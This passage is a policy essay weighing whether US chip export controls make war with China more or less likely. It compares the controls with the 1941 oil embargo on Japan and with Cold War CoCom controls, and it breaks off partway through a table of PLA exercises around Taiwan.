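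U.S. officials deliberately left gaps in their restrictions on fuel sales to Japan, which could still buy lower-octane fuel that its aircraft could use, as James Gibney notes in Bloomberg Opinion's *Japan's Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump's Huawei Ban* (2019). The historian Jonathan Utley told Gibney that Secretary of State Cordell Hull wanted to keep Japan dependent on the West to deter it from expanding further south. Some defenders of chip exports to China now make much the same argument. An internal U.S. State Department paper gives further reasons for continuing oil sales: the American public disliked sanctions, and other oil-producing countries would not join an embargo unless the United States promised them military help.

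On 2 July 1941 Japan's leaders decided to continue their southward advance, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Later that month their troops occupied southern Indochina, a French colony from which they could reach Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. President Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Netherlands did the same.

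Roosevelt did not intend to stop all oil sales to Japan. He had warned the year before that a complete cut-off would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. Japan now needed an export licence for each purchase and a second permit to release the dollars to pay for it, and Roosevelt meant to use this system as a noose that he could "jerk now and then". Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, ran the committee on frozen funds. He and other officials who wanted a full embargo refused every request. Roosevelt discovered in August that no oil was leaving, and let the refusals stand. Historians do not know exactly why, but he may have thought that relenting would look like a retreat.

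Japan already had export licences for 21.9 million barrels of crude oil and 7.1 million barrels of petrol, according to Friar Musings' *The Financial Freeze* (2026), a blog post summarising Edward Miller's research. That was about eleven months of supply at the 1941 rate. Together with the oil Japan had in storage, the licensed fuel would have lasted until the end of 1943. Japan could not pay for any of the licensed fuel without approval from Acheson's committee.

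### Eighteen months of oil

By December Japan had lost over 90 percent of its oil supply and nearly 70 percent of its trade, according to the publisher's description of *No Choice but War*, a history of the embargo. Record estimates that Japan's oil stocks would have lasted 18 to 24 months at normal consumption, and much less if it fought a major campaign. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. Teiichi Suzuki, who headed the economic planning board, said in September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use.

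Japan was also losing a shipbuilding race. Its navy had 70 percent of the American navy's tonnage in late 1941. Japanese planners expected this to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944, because Congress had ordered a huge expansion of the American fleet in July 1940. The planners saw little chance of winning a long war, but thought their chances would never again be as good.

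The Dutch East Indies produced only 3 percent of the world's oil, compared with 63 percent for the United States, but that was enough to meet Japan's import needs. By mid-August the army and navy had agreed on a plan to seize the islands. The army had hoped to start with British Malaya and avoid attacking the American-held Philippines for as long as possible. The navy objected that American ships and aircraft there could cut the route from the Indies to Japan. The final plan was to attack Malaya and the Philippines at the same time.

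Japan added the attack on Pearl Harbor to its war plan late. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had been working on the raid since January 1941, but many naval officers thought it too risky and accepted it only in mid-October, after he had offered to resign. The raid was meant to keep the American fleet away while Japan took the Indies. Japan never planned to invade the United States. Its leaders hoped that Americans would tire of fighting for distant islands and accept a settlement.

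Japan could have regained its trade only by leaving China and Indochina and abandoning its alliance with Germany. In October the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, urged the war minister, Hideki Tojo, to give way on China for a time. Tojo refused, Konoye resigned, and Tojo replaced him. In November Tojo warned his colleagues that in two years Japan would have no oil for military use and would become "a third-class nation" if it "just sat tight". The cabinet set an end-of-month deadline for talks, and Japan attacked on 7 December.

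### Did the embargo cause the war or fix its date?

Edward Miller, in *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007, reissued 2023), puts the most weight on American policy. He argues that the freeze mattered far more than the earlier trade bans. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Japan lost its rail link to Europe, and the dollar was the only currency it could still use for foreign trade. Miller concludes that the United States provoked the war it was trying to prevent. He also finds that no American agency worked out what the freeze would do to Japan's economy as a whole, and thinks that leaders who had seen such a study would have chosen differently. Friar Musings doubts this, because the State and Treasury departments already knew a good deal about conditions in Japan.

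Barnhart begins his account two decades earlier, when the Japanese army decided that it must conquer the resources it lacked. In his view, the embargo confirmed a fear that Japanese officers already had. But he also blames officials in Washington, who knew how vulnerable Japan was and wrongly concluded that it would never risk a war. Acheson wrote later that "no rational Japanese could believe" an attack would bring anything but disaster.

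Record considers Japanese aggression the root cause of the war and thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941, but he also says the embargo provoked Japan instead of deterring it.

Japan's leaders accepted the risk of war on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, which supports the view that the embargo mostly determined when war came. But they had not yet chosen war with the United States. Their first objectives were Thailand and Indochina, and Konoye still hoped for a deal with Washington. They did not agree on a plan to attack the Dutch, the British and the Americans until they had lost their oil.

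Whether the embargo caused the war or only set its date also matters less than it seems, since a war delayed long enough may never happen. Utley argues that if the confrontation had been delayed until spring 1942, Japan might have avoided it indefinitely. By then, American forces would have been much stronger and a German victory would have looked less likely. The Soviet army began to drive the Germans back from Moscow only two days before Pearl Harbor.

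In the terms used earlier, the freeze cut q, the chance of getting supplies in peacetime, to nearly zero unless Japan gave up its conquests. The chance of holding the supplies after a war, s, looked fairly high because neither Britain nor the Netherlands could defend its colonies. Japan's dependence on oil, which had restrained it for years, became a reason to attack.

### Are chips like oil?

Others have also made Copeland's comparison of Chinese chips with Japanese oil. A week after the October 2022 rules, James Rogan, a former American diplomat, wrote in the Washington Examiner that the rules were necessary but made war more likely, and he cited Japan (*Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer*). Ray Dalio, who founded the investment firm Bridgewater, told a conference a year later that "chips is like oil back then" (Pringle 2023, *Ray Dalio warns Biden's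 chip ban is similar to the pre-WW2 oil sanctions*). Dalio offered this as a warning and did not examine it. Gibney had drawn the parallel in 2019, after the United States restricted sales to Huawei, but said he did not expect those restrictions to start a war.

Oil and chips differ most in how quickly a shortage takes effect. If a country with 20 months of oil in storage loses all its oil imports, its ships stop after 20 months. If a country loses its imports of AI chips, and a fifth of the chips it owns wear out each year, it still has two thirds of them after 20 months. Chips that go into new phones and cars are more like oil, because factories use them up every day, but China can still import or make most of those.

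A country without new AI chips still falls behind rivals who keep buying them. In this respect the controls resemble the naval race more than the oil embargo. Japanese admirals watched their fleet shrink relative to the American one and preferred to fight early, and a Chinese planner could reason the same way about computing power. But Japan's leaders had to act before their fuel ran out. A growing gap in computing power creates no such deadline, so China's leaders can wait a year to see whether SMIC and Huawei catch up.

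Japan could also seize the oil it needed. Dutch and British crews wrecked many of the oil installations before they retreated, but Japanese engineers restored most of the lost production within two years. Holding the wells was still not enough, because American submarines sank the tankers that carried the oil to Japan. Captured chip fabs, unlike the oil wells, would still need their foreign suppliers to operate.

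The 1941 embargo stopped most of Japan's foreign trade, while the chip controls cover a small part of China's, and China still imports hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year. By 1941, Japan had been at war in China for four years and had lost 180,000 soldiers there, which made withdrawal very hard for its army to accept. China is not at war today, and both it and the United States have nuclear weapons.

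China's position is worse than Japan's in one way, because the United States has never said what China could do to end the chip controls. Japan knew what it had to give up to get its oil back, though the terms were intolerable. Sullivan's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible has no end point, so Chinese leaders have little reason to expect that concessions would restore their access. But they do not face a public choice between surrender and war, and pride mattered a great deal when Japan's leaders faced one. Nagano said that Japan would rather go down fighting than surrender, which would mean "spiritual as well as physical ruin".

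The most relevant part of the Japanese case may be how a limited restriction became a total one. Acheson's committee needed no new law because it could refuse permits. The chip controls also work through licences, so BIS could end sales of H200s to China by no longer granting them. Beijing would see the sales stop without knowing whether the president had made the decision.

### Fear of blockade in the 1930s

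In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that the threat of sanctions between the world wars helped push Germany, Italy and Japan towards self-sufficiency and conquest.

The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War contributed to the deaths of hundreds of thousands of civilians. The victors then built economic sanctions into the League of Nations, which they founded in 1920, hoping that the threat alone would stop aggressors. The threat seems to have worked on small countries. Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925 withdrew troops from a neighbour's territory under the threat of sanctions.

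Larger powers could try to make themselves immune to sanctions. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, most League members stopped buying Italian goods and lending Italy money, but kept selling it oil. Mussolini announced a drive for self-sufficiency in March 1936, while the sanctions were still in force, and completed the conquest in May. Germany began its Four-Year Plan later that year, with large investments in synthetic fuel and rubber. Mulder thinks that German leaders had watched the sanctions on Italy and wanted to be ready for a blockade against Germany. Synthetic products were expensive and could not replace everything, so Germany looked to other countries' land for security.

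Barnhart's account of the Japanese army supports part of this argument, because army officers had been studying the blockade of Germany since the 1920s. China's recent history is similar. The country set its chip targets in 2014 and 2015, after milder American restrictions but years before the current ones.

These governments had other reasons for conquest, which weakens the argument. Hitler called for land in the east in *Mein Kampf* in the mid-1920s, when nobody was threatening Germany with sanctions. Italy invaded Ethiopia before the League imposed sanctions. Any government that plans a major war will also try to protect itself against blockade, so the wish to fight may have led to the search for self-sufficiency, rather than the reverse. The threat of sanctions could still have made that search more urgent, even if it did not cause the wars.

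China's efforts to replace foreign suppliers are hard to interpret for the same reason. A government might do this because it fears losing those suppliers or because it intends to do something that will make them leave, and its factories would look the same in both cases.

### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

Most of the NATO countries and Japan belonged to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated without a treaty. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) ask what CoCom's history implies for the controls on China. They mainly examine whether such controls work, not whether they cause wars.

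Lind and Mastanduno find that the lists of restricted goods tended to grow. In the 1960s the members kept to a fairly narrow set of military goods, and the system worked reasonably well. In 1976 a report for the US Defense Department argued that manufacturing know-how mattered more than finished products. Restricting know-how brought in a much wider range of technology, because the same know-how serves civilian and military factories. Crises also lengthened the lists. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, some of its troops arrived in trucks from a factory with Western equipment, and Washington pressed its allies to restrict even ordinary personal computers. Members of Congress also gained by accusing officials of being too lax. Lind and Mastanduno think that all these pressures now act on the chip controls.

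The Soviet Union was very good at getting round Western export controls. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were working to steal foreign technology, including some sixty near Silicon Valley. A CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Some companies sold technology willingly. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba refused at first but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar machines.

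Estimates of how far CoCom held the Soviet Union back are rough. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export controls, judged in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the department later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and that Soviet spying had cut it to between four and six by the mid-1980s. The figures are hard to reconcile, and both come from the department that wanted the controls. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military power.

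Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy held back Soviet technology more than CoCom did. Factory managers had to meet quotas, so trying out a new machine was a risk with little reward. Engineers who copied Western equipment usually finished after the West had moved on to newer designs. At one chemical plant, managers made the British supplier rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three turns anticlockwise.

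China is better at using what it gets. Its firms have absorbed foreign technology in solar panels and batteries and now lead the world in both. Lind and Mastanduno list other differences that make controls harder today:

- **Trade:** The Soviet bloc took at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
- **Threat:** Soviet forces directly threatened most CoCom members. The Netherlands, which controls the most important chipmaking machines, faces no direct threat from China.
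- **Organisation:** CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once. The United States now negotiates with each ally separately, and Chinese firms have used the delays to stockpile machines.
- **Retaliation:** China can withhold minerals that its opponents need.

The United States and its allies quarrelled over export controls even during the Cold War, when cooperation was easier. In the early 1980s the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told the companies to fulfil their contracts. Lind and Mastanduno therefore oppose proposals for a new CoCom.

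### Why CoCom did not lead to war

For more than 40 years, until it broke up in 1991, the Soviet Union lacked technology it badly wanted, but it never attacked a CoCom member to get it. Nuclear weapons are the most obvious reason. The Soviet Union also had its own oil and most other raw materials, so the embargo could slow its progress but not halt its army.

Technology is also easier to steal than oil. A spy who copies the plans of a machine gets most of what the embargo was meant to deny, but nobody could have smuggled 30 million barrels of oil a year into Japan. Leaks made CoCom less effective and perhaps safer, because Soviet leaders always had some prospect of catching up without fighting. Chips are closer to technology than to oil in this respect. Chinese buyers have smuggled them in small packages and hired engineers who know how to make chipmaking machines. If the United States stops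 this, the controls will hold China back more, but they will also lose the leaks that may have made CoCom safer.

The two cases fit poorly with the simplest form of the autarky argument. The Soviet Union had little trade with the West to lose but did not go to war with it, while Japan attacked the United States despite depending heavily on American goods. Defenders of the argument can reply that nuclear weapons restrained the Soviet Union regardless of trade, and that Japan had already lost its trade when it decided to fight. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that other factors mattered more than how much each country depended on trade.

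A closer but less often cited parallel is the United States' ban on nearly all trade with China, which lasted from December 1950, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, until 1971. The two countries came close to fighting over Taiwan in 1954–55 and 1958, when China shelled islands held by the government in Taipei. Neither crisis became a war, though China had almost no American trade to lose. But China had a weak navy and no nuclear weapons at the time, so it had little hope of taking Taiwan.

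### What a few chosen cases can show

People remember the embargo on Japan because a war followed, and defenders of controls remember CoCom because none did. Two cases chosen this way are almost no help in estimating how often embargoes lead to war. Even in a random sample of two embargoes, the chance of exactly one leading to war would be 32 percent whether the true risk was 20 percent or 80 percent (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32).

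The cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Japan's attack shows that a government may start a war it expects to lose if the fighting lasts, so showing that an attack on Taiwan would ruin China does not rule one out. CoCom shows that a great power can face a ban on advanced technology for decades without going to war over it.

Earlier embargoes can show what signs of war risk to look for. Japan's leaders held 56 high-level meetings on the question of war between April and December 1941, and the records show that they repeatedly discussed fuel stocks, ship ratios and deadlines. If the chip controls were pushing China towards war in the same way, its leaders would be asking how many months they had left. China's published plans for chips instead run to 2030 and are based on having time to build what it cannot buy.

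## The case that controls deter or delay war

Defenders of the controls argue that China will put off a war over Taiwan while it still depends on foreign suppliers and its armed forces are short of computing power. So they want China's search for substitutes to take as long as possible. They also think the controls make threats of wartime sanctions more credible.

### Keeping China dependent

Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, made the argument about dependence in his 2023 chapter for the Hoover Institution study. He wrote that an attack on Taiwan would be an act of optimism, because Xi Jinping would have to believe that war would get him more than peace and that China could manage the consequences. Pottinger wants Xi to expect a supply shock too severe for China to manage.

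He would deny China the means of making chips but mostly let it keep buying them. He compares this to selling China oil while preventing it from becoming OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. He would block sales only of chips for supercomputers, hypersonic missiles and other advanced military and surveillance systems.

Pottinger also wanted to restrict the parts that go into chipmaking machines. Chinese toolmakers buy power supplies, vacuum systems and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place, from firms in the United States, Japan and Europe. NAURA, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had sales of $1.2 billion in 2021 and relied on American suppliers such as MKS Instruments and Japanese ones such as Kyocera. Without their parts, it would struggle to build substitutes for the foreign machines that China can no longer buy. He also wanted to stop sales of equipment for 28-nanometre chips, and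 suggested that the Netherlands could achieve much of this quietly by having ASML serve its customers outside China first.

Pottinger's argument is the reverse of the autarky argument. He holds that controls slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency more than they motivate it, and the critics hold the opposite. If progress is China's effort multiplied by what each unit of effort achieves, the answer depends on the size of the two effects. Suppose controls raise effort by half. Pottinger is right if missing parts reduce what each unit achieves by 40 percent, because China then moves at 90 percent of its former speed (1.5 × 0.6). If the reduction is only 20 percent, China moves at 120 percent of its former speed, and the critics are right.

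The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), where Pottinger chairs the China program, stresses that China's effort to become self-sufficient in chips began long before the controls. But the effort has grown since. In December 2025 Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion, on top of an estimated $145 billion over the previous decade. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose more than 53 percent in early 2025, although total investment in chips dipped. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that he was leading over 2,000 companies towards more than 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, thinks this might be achievable for older chips and packaging, but not for the chips that power AI.

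The earlier evidence on Chinese production suggests that the critics are right about etching and cleaning tools and that Pottinger is right about lithography, which matters more for now. Restricting parts is meant to make other tools as hard to replace as lithography machines. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for stronger controls on such parts, but by June 2026 the administration had not followed through.

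McKinney's objection, that imposing controls in peacetime uses up the threat of imposing them, applies less to Pottinger's 2023 plan than to later policy, which also restricts AI chips. It applies more to Pottinger's newer proposals. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) told a House committee that Congress should reverse the decision to sell H200s and that Dutch and Japanese firms should face the same limits as American ones on servicing equipment in Chinese fabs. A service ban now would leave the allies with less to withdraw in a war. It would also reduce Chinese output and so increase China's need for imported chips, but that need helps to deter China only if it can keep importing them.

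Pottinger dismisses the idea that selling China good chips would make it "addicted" to them. He quotes Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said in January 2026 that China imports technology "to catch up better". Anyone who wants China to stay dependent has good reason to concentrate on equipment, because Beijing can ration imported chips but can't order anyone in China to produce an EUV machine.

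Pottinger grants that export controls tend to "delay, rather than deny", and that chips are unlikely to be a main factor in a decision to invade. Rasser thinks keeping China dependent indefinitely "isn't realistic". If so, the controls can at best delay for some years a fall in L, the income China would lose by fighting.

### Which weapons need new chips

The second part of the defence is about p, China's chance of winning. Most weapons in service don't need the chips that the controls cover. The South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won't affect PLA immediately* (2023) reports that Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing military think tank, said China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) mainly uses 45- and 28-nanometre chips in its weapons. According to ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*, many chips in American weapons are older than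 those in an 8-bit Nintendo console. Weapons take many years to develop, and a chip in a missile has to survive heat, vibration and jamming, so the newest and fastest chip is seldom the best choice. The military commentator Song Zhongping told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that a decades-old Western arms embargo had already forced China to make its own chips for military equipment.

Advanced chips matter more for the computers that design weapons and help commanders to use them.

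| Military use | Chips needed | What the controls can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles, aircraft and radars in service | Mostly 28 nanometres and older | Very little |
| Simulating nuclear weapons and hypersonic flight | Large numbers of fast processors in supercomputers | Speed and detail of the simulations |
| Running AI that analyses images or suggests targets | Some AI processors, which can be Chinese | Cost and scale |
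| Training the most capable AI models | Tens of thousands of the best AI processors | How soon new models arrive and how good they are |

The software that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has requested shows how it might use advanced chips in a war over Taiwan. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines. Others were for software to help choose targets, and one was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA wants AI to help with decisions partly because it doubts its officers' judgement.

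Finding American ships and submarines would matter a great deal, because China's chance of winning depends heavily on keeping the US Navy away. But most of the contracts were small and had to be finished within three to six months, which suggests the work was experimental. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which systems worked or whether the PLA adopted them.

### How the PLA gets restricted chips

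The PLA has long preferred American processors for AI. In an older study, the Georgetown University research centre CSET could identify 97 AI chips in the PLA's public purchase records, and American companies had designed nearly all of them.

The PLA kept requesting advanced American AI chips after the controls began. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Of the more than 540 records that name a particular processor, 177 name Nvidia's A100, which Washington restricted in October 2022, and 58 name the newer H100. Some units requested Chinese-branded servers containing Nvidia chips. A logistics unit bought time on a commercial company's processors, so the chips never had to be delivered to a military address.

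WireScreen concludes that the controls added cost and friction for China's military, including failed tenders and shortages, but did not cut it off. The claim that it wasn't cut off may go too far, since The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the records don't show whether restricted chips reached the military.

The PLA has sought Nvidia chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says it "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. An earlier request, for supercomputer time, required the supplier to offer Nvidia chips. Some suppliers do advertise Chinese chips. The defence contractor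 Shanxi 100 Trust, for example, promotes its use of Huawei's AI processors, according to BusinessWorld.

Most of these quantities are small. The largest contract WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 computers costing about $55 million. Even with eight AI chips in each computer, the cluster would have fewer than 4,000. An army with government backing can probably get that many through smugglers and middlemen, however strict the rules are.

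The controls can have a larger effect on the companies that supply the PLA with AI models. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, including one to direct a group of unmanned vehicles and one for use in psychological warfare. Many of the models the PLA wants were trained on American-designed chips. If a chip shortage delays these companies' next models, the PLA will also get them later.

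### How long the delay is

Estimates of the delay differ mainly because they measure different things. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out in June 2026 that Huawei's newest AI chip was still worse than Nvidia's H100 from 2022, a lag of more than three years. But some of that lag would exist without the controls, since Nvidia also leads its American competitors. The delay caused by the controls is the difference between China's actual progress and the progress it would have made without them.

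Chris McGuire, a former US official, comes closer to measuring that difference in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025. He estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than its own factories could supply in a year until 2028 or 2029. Withholding those chips therefore delays the growth of China's computing power by two to three years. Washington has since allowed smaller sales. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calculated that the January 2026 rule would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s.

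The delay in AI models has been much shorter. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* cites a Stanford estimate that the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one by March 2026, down from a gap of over 30 percentage points. One reason is that developers keep getting the same performance from less computing power, as James Sanders of CNAS explained to The Cipher Brief. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power can match that ability about two years later. Smuggled chips and training on American models' outputs shorten the delay further.

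None of these figures measures a delay in military power. Andrei Chang, who edits a military magazine, predicted in October 2023 that the controls would not affect the PLA's new equipment for two or three years, because China had stockpiled chips and tools. He expected a longer-term effect because the PLA uses up chips quickly and Chinese fabs depend on foreign machines. The two-to-three-year period has just ended, so it is too early to tell whether he was right about the longer term.

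The PLA's organisation may also delay its use of AI more than a lack of chips does. Buying a good model is much quicker than training officers to use it and connecting it to thousands of sensors and weapons. Probasco and colleagues similarly argue that although US companies have the best models, the US armed forces will not necessarily put AI to use faster than China's.

### What a few years are worth

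McKinney and Harris (2024) argue in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* that the danger of war will peak soon, because China has mostly finished a cycle of military modernisation while the United States is still in the middle of one. They cite a projection that the number of missile cells in the US fleet, one measure of its firepower, will fall 13 percent by 2032. The US Air Force will not have its new B-21 bomber in large numbers until the 2030s, when Japan's higher defence spending should also start to have an effect.

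The value of a delay depends on whether the risk of war is concentrated in the next few years. In the invented example below, the risk of war over 30 years without controls is about 26 percent in both cases. In the first, the risk is 4 percent a year for five years and 0.4 percent a year after that. In the second, it is 1 percent every year. Controls halve the yearly risk for three years, starting either now or in the sixth year.

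| | No controls | Risk halved in years 1–3 | Risk halved in years 6–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger peaks soon | 26.2% | 21.5% | 25.8% |
| Danger lasts for decades | 26.0% | 24.9% | 24.9% |

If the danger peaks soon, only an early delay would help much, and the controls probably won't produce one. The missiles, ships and aircraft that China would use before 2030 contain chips it can already make, and its military AI is still largely experimental. The controls should affect its forces more in the 2030s, when McKinney and Harris expect the balance to be improving for Taiwan anyway.

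If the danger lasts for decades, three years of delay reduces it only slightly. A lasting lag that halved the risk for all 30 years would lower the total from 26 to 14 percent, but few defenders of the controls expect to hold China back that long. Rasser says the controls provide time, and that their value depends on whether the United States and its allies use it to extend their lead, build safer supply chains and strengthen their alliances. A few years would also matter more if AI far beyond human ability were close, and Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* treats that condition as central to the case for the controls.

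McKinney and Harris object that China's leaders can see this too, and may decide that war is "better now than later". Controls whose military benefits come in the 2030s could therefore raise the risk of war in the late 2020s.

### The risk of selling freely

Lifting the controls would carry its own risk of war. Pottinger warned Congress that Nvidia's H200 chips would help China with nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, autonomous drones, precision strikes and simulations for planning and training. If the chips raised China's chance of winning a war, they would make war more attractive to China.

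In the starting example, a rise in China's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent matters as much as a 5-point fall in the trade it would lose. Critics who count only the controls' effect on trade leave out China's chance of winning.

How much chip sales would raise China's chance of winning is much less certain. The PLA already seems able to get modest numbers of restricted chips, so sales would help it mainly by improving China's commercial AI models. Those models were close to American ones even under the controls. If China had to search the western Pacific for submarines, the extra computing power for running the models might matter more than their quality.

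Better military AI could also cause a war that neither side wants. Probasco and colleagues warn that China could misjudge American actions in a crisis and escalate if it relies too heavily on software to interpret events. Withholding chips reduces that danger only if it leads the PLA to use such software less. If the PLA instead runs worse software on worse chips, the danger could grow.

### Making threats of sanctions believable

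The third argument for the controls is that they give Beijing evidence that the United States would carry out a threat of sanctions. Any government can threaten sanctions, so a threat alone is weak evidence that it would impose them. The October 2022 controls cost American companies sales, and Washington adopted them before its allies had agreed to do the same. Pottinger calls them a "down payment" that showed the United States would accept losses before asking its allies to.

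Export controls credibly signal that a government would impose wartime sanctions only if governments that would not impose them are less likely to adopt the controls. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the allies would impose severe sanctions over Taiwan. If allies who would do so are twice as likely to adopt costly controls as allies who would not, seeing the controls should raise Beijing's estimate to 67 percent. If both are equally likely to adopt them, perhaps because the controls also protect their own industries, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

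Several studies have examined whether China would believe such threats. In CSIS's *Sunk Costs*, Gerard DiPippo and Jude Blanchette report that Chinese analysts already expect American sanctions in a crisis over Taiwan, so China's leaders have probably taken some of the harm into account. But the leaders don't know how severe the sanctions would be or how many countries would join. DiPippo and Blanchette conclude that the prospect of sanctions can help deter China in ordinary times but would add little once a crisis had begun. By then Xi might see backing down as a greater threat to his power than sanctions.

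Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine even though his economic officials had reportedly warned him that sanctions would do more damage than they did. DiPippo and Blanchette think he expected to win before the West could agree on severe measures. They conclude that threats of sanctions would be "toothless" if Xi Jinping expected a quick victory or doubted that the United States would fight.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2022), an American defence think tank, is somewhat more hopeful. It suggests that Chinese leaders who doubt the United States would fight for Taiwan may still believe it would impose sanctions, and it wants Washington to announce those sanctions before a crisis. An early threat matters more against China than it did against Russia because, according to CSIS's *Deterrence First*, sanctions could not realistically bring down China's war effort, so their only sensible purpose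 is to prevent an attack.

Allied unity is the weakest part of the threat. RAND's *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency* (Shatz, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) considered what the United States, Australia, Japan and Britain would do if an attack seemed likely within three to six months. It found that the three allies were highly unlikely to impose sanctions in advance without strong American pressure. Australia would first have to see a threat to its own security, and Japan would worry about its citizens and assets in China. The EU would matter too, because it buys nearly 40 percent of the clothes, toys and footwear that China sells to G7 and EU countries, according to The Diplomat's *Ukraine-Related Sanctions Lessons for a Taiwan Conflict Scenario* (2024).

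The threat is also hard to believe because the sanctions would hurt the countries that imposed them. Rhodium Group's *Retaliation and Resilience* projects heavy losses for both the G7 and China, though it finds that China is becoming more resilient. In *On Day One*, Bromley and Freymann think China would withstand sanctions meant to force a sudden economic break. They want Washington to publish a plan for separating the US and Chinese economies from the first day of a crisis, as part of a wider programme for economic recovery. Beijing might find this plan easier to believe because the allies could better afford to carry it out.

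The chip controls have become a less convincing signal of allied unity. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to adopt restrictions like America's. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their companies' equipment. The bill covers ASML's better DUV machines and support for those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). On 26 November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". Chinese officials can easily learn of the dispute, which Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) covered at length.

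The Dutch objection is weak evidence of what the Netherlands would do after an invasion. DiPippo and Blanchette expect an invasion would unite the allies. They are less confident that the allies would unite after a partial blockade or another ambiguous move, when each could find a reason to wait. If the Netherlands adopts tighter controls only because American law forces it to, China will learn more about Washington's power over its allies than about their willingness to bear losses for Taiwan.

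Washington has also sent mixed signals. When it tightened the rules in November 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Ten months earlier, the government had agreed to license H200 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes that American governments once refused to use export controls as bargaining chips. Washington's willingness to sell a restricted product for a fee gives Beijing some reason to think it would also bargain away sanctions.

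Steady and united controls would show Beijing that the allies are willing to lose money to hurt China, which makes their threats more believable. But even these controls would suggest that the allies mean to hold China back whether or not it attacks Taiwan, and a threat of punishment restrains China only if its leaders believe they can avoid the punishment by keeping the peace. The Pentagon's 2022 defence strategy, which McKinney and Harris quote, says that deterrence depends partly on how a rival expects the status quo to change if it does not use force.

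## What China has done since 2022

By December 2026, China had been under nationwide chip controls for four years, so its conduct offers a rough test of the arguments. If the controls provoke China, it should have put more pressure on Taiwan or the United States after Washington tightened them, and perhaps less after they were relaxed.

### Controls and exercises side by side

*Key PLA actions around Taiwan (2022–25)* (Jiang, 2026), a timeline in the state newspaper China Daily, lists seven large exercises and the event that prompted each. The table below sets them beside the main changes in the controls and adds two surges in military activity that Taiwan reported but China did not announce. Lai Ching-te was Taiwan's vice-president until May 2024 and has been its president since.

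| Date | Chip controls | Exercise around Taiwan, with Beijing's reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | | Live-fire drills: Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei |
| October 2022 | Tightened: US rules for all of China | |
| April 2023 | | Joint Sword: President Tsai Ing-wen's trip to the United States |
| July 2023 | Tightened: Japanese equipment rules | |
| August 2023 | | Patrols and training: Lai's trip to the United States |
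| September 2023 | Tightened: Dutch equipment rules | |
| October 2023 | Tightened: US closes gaps in its chip rules | |
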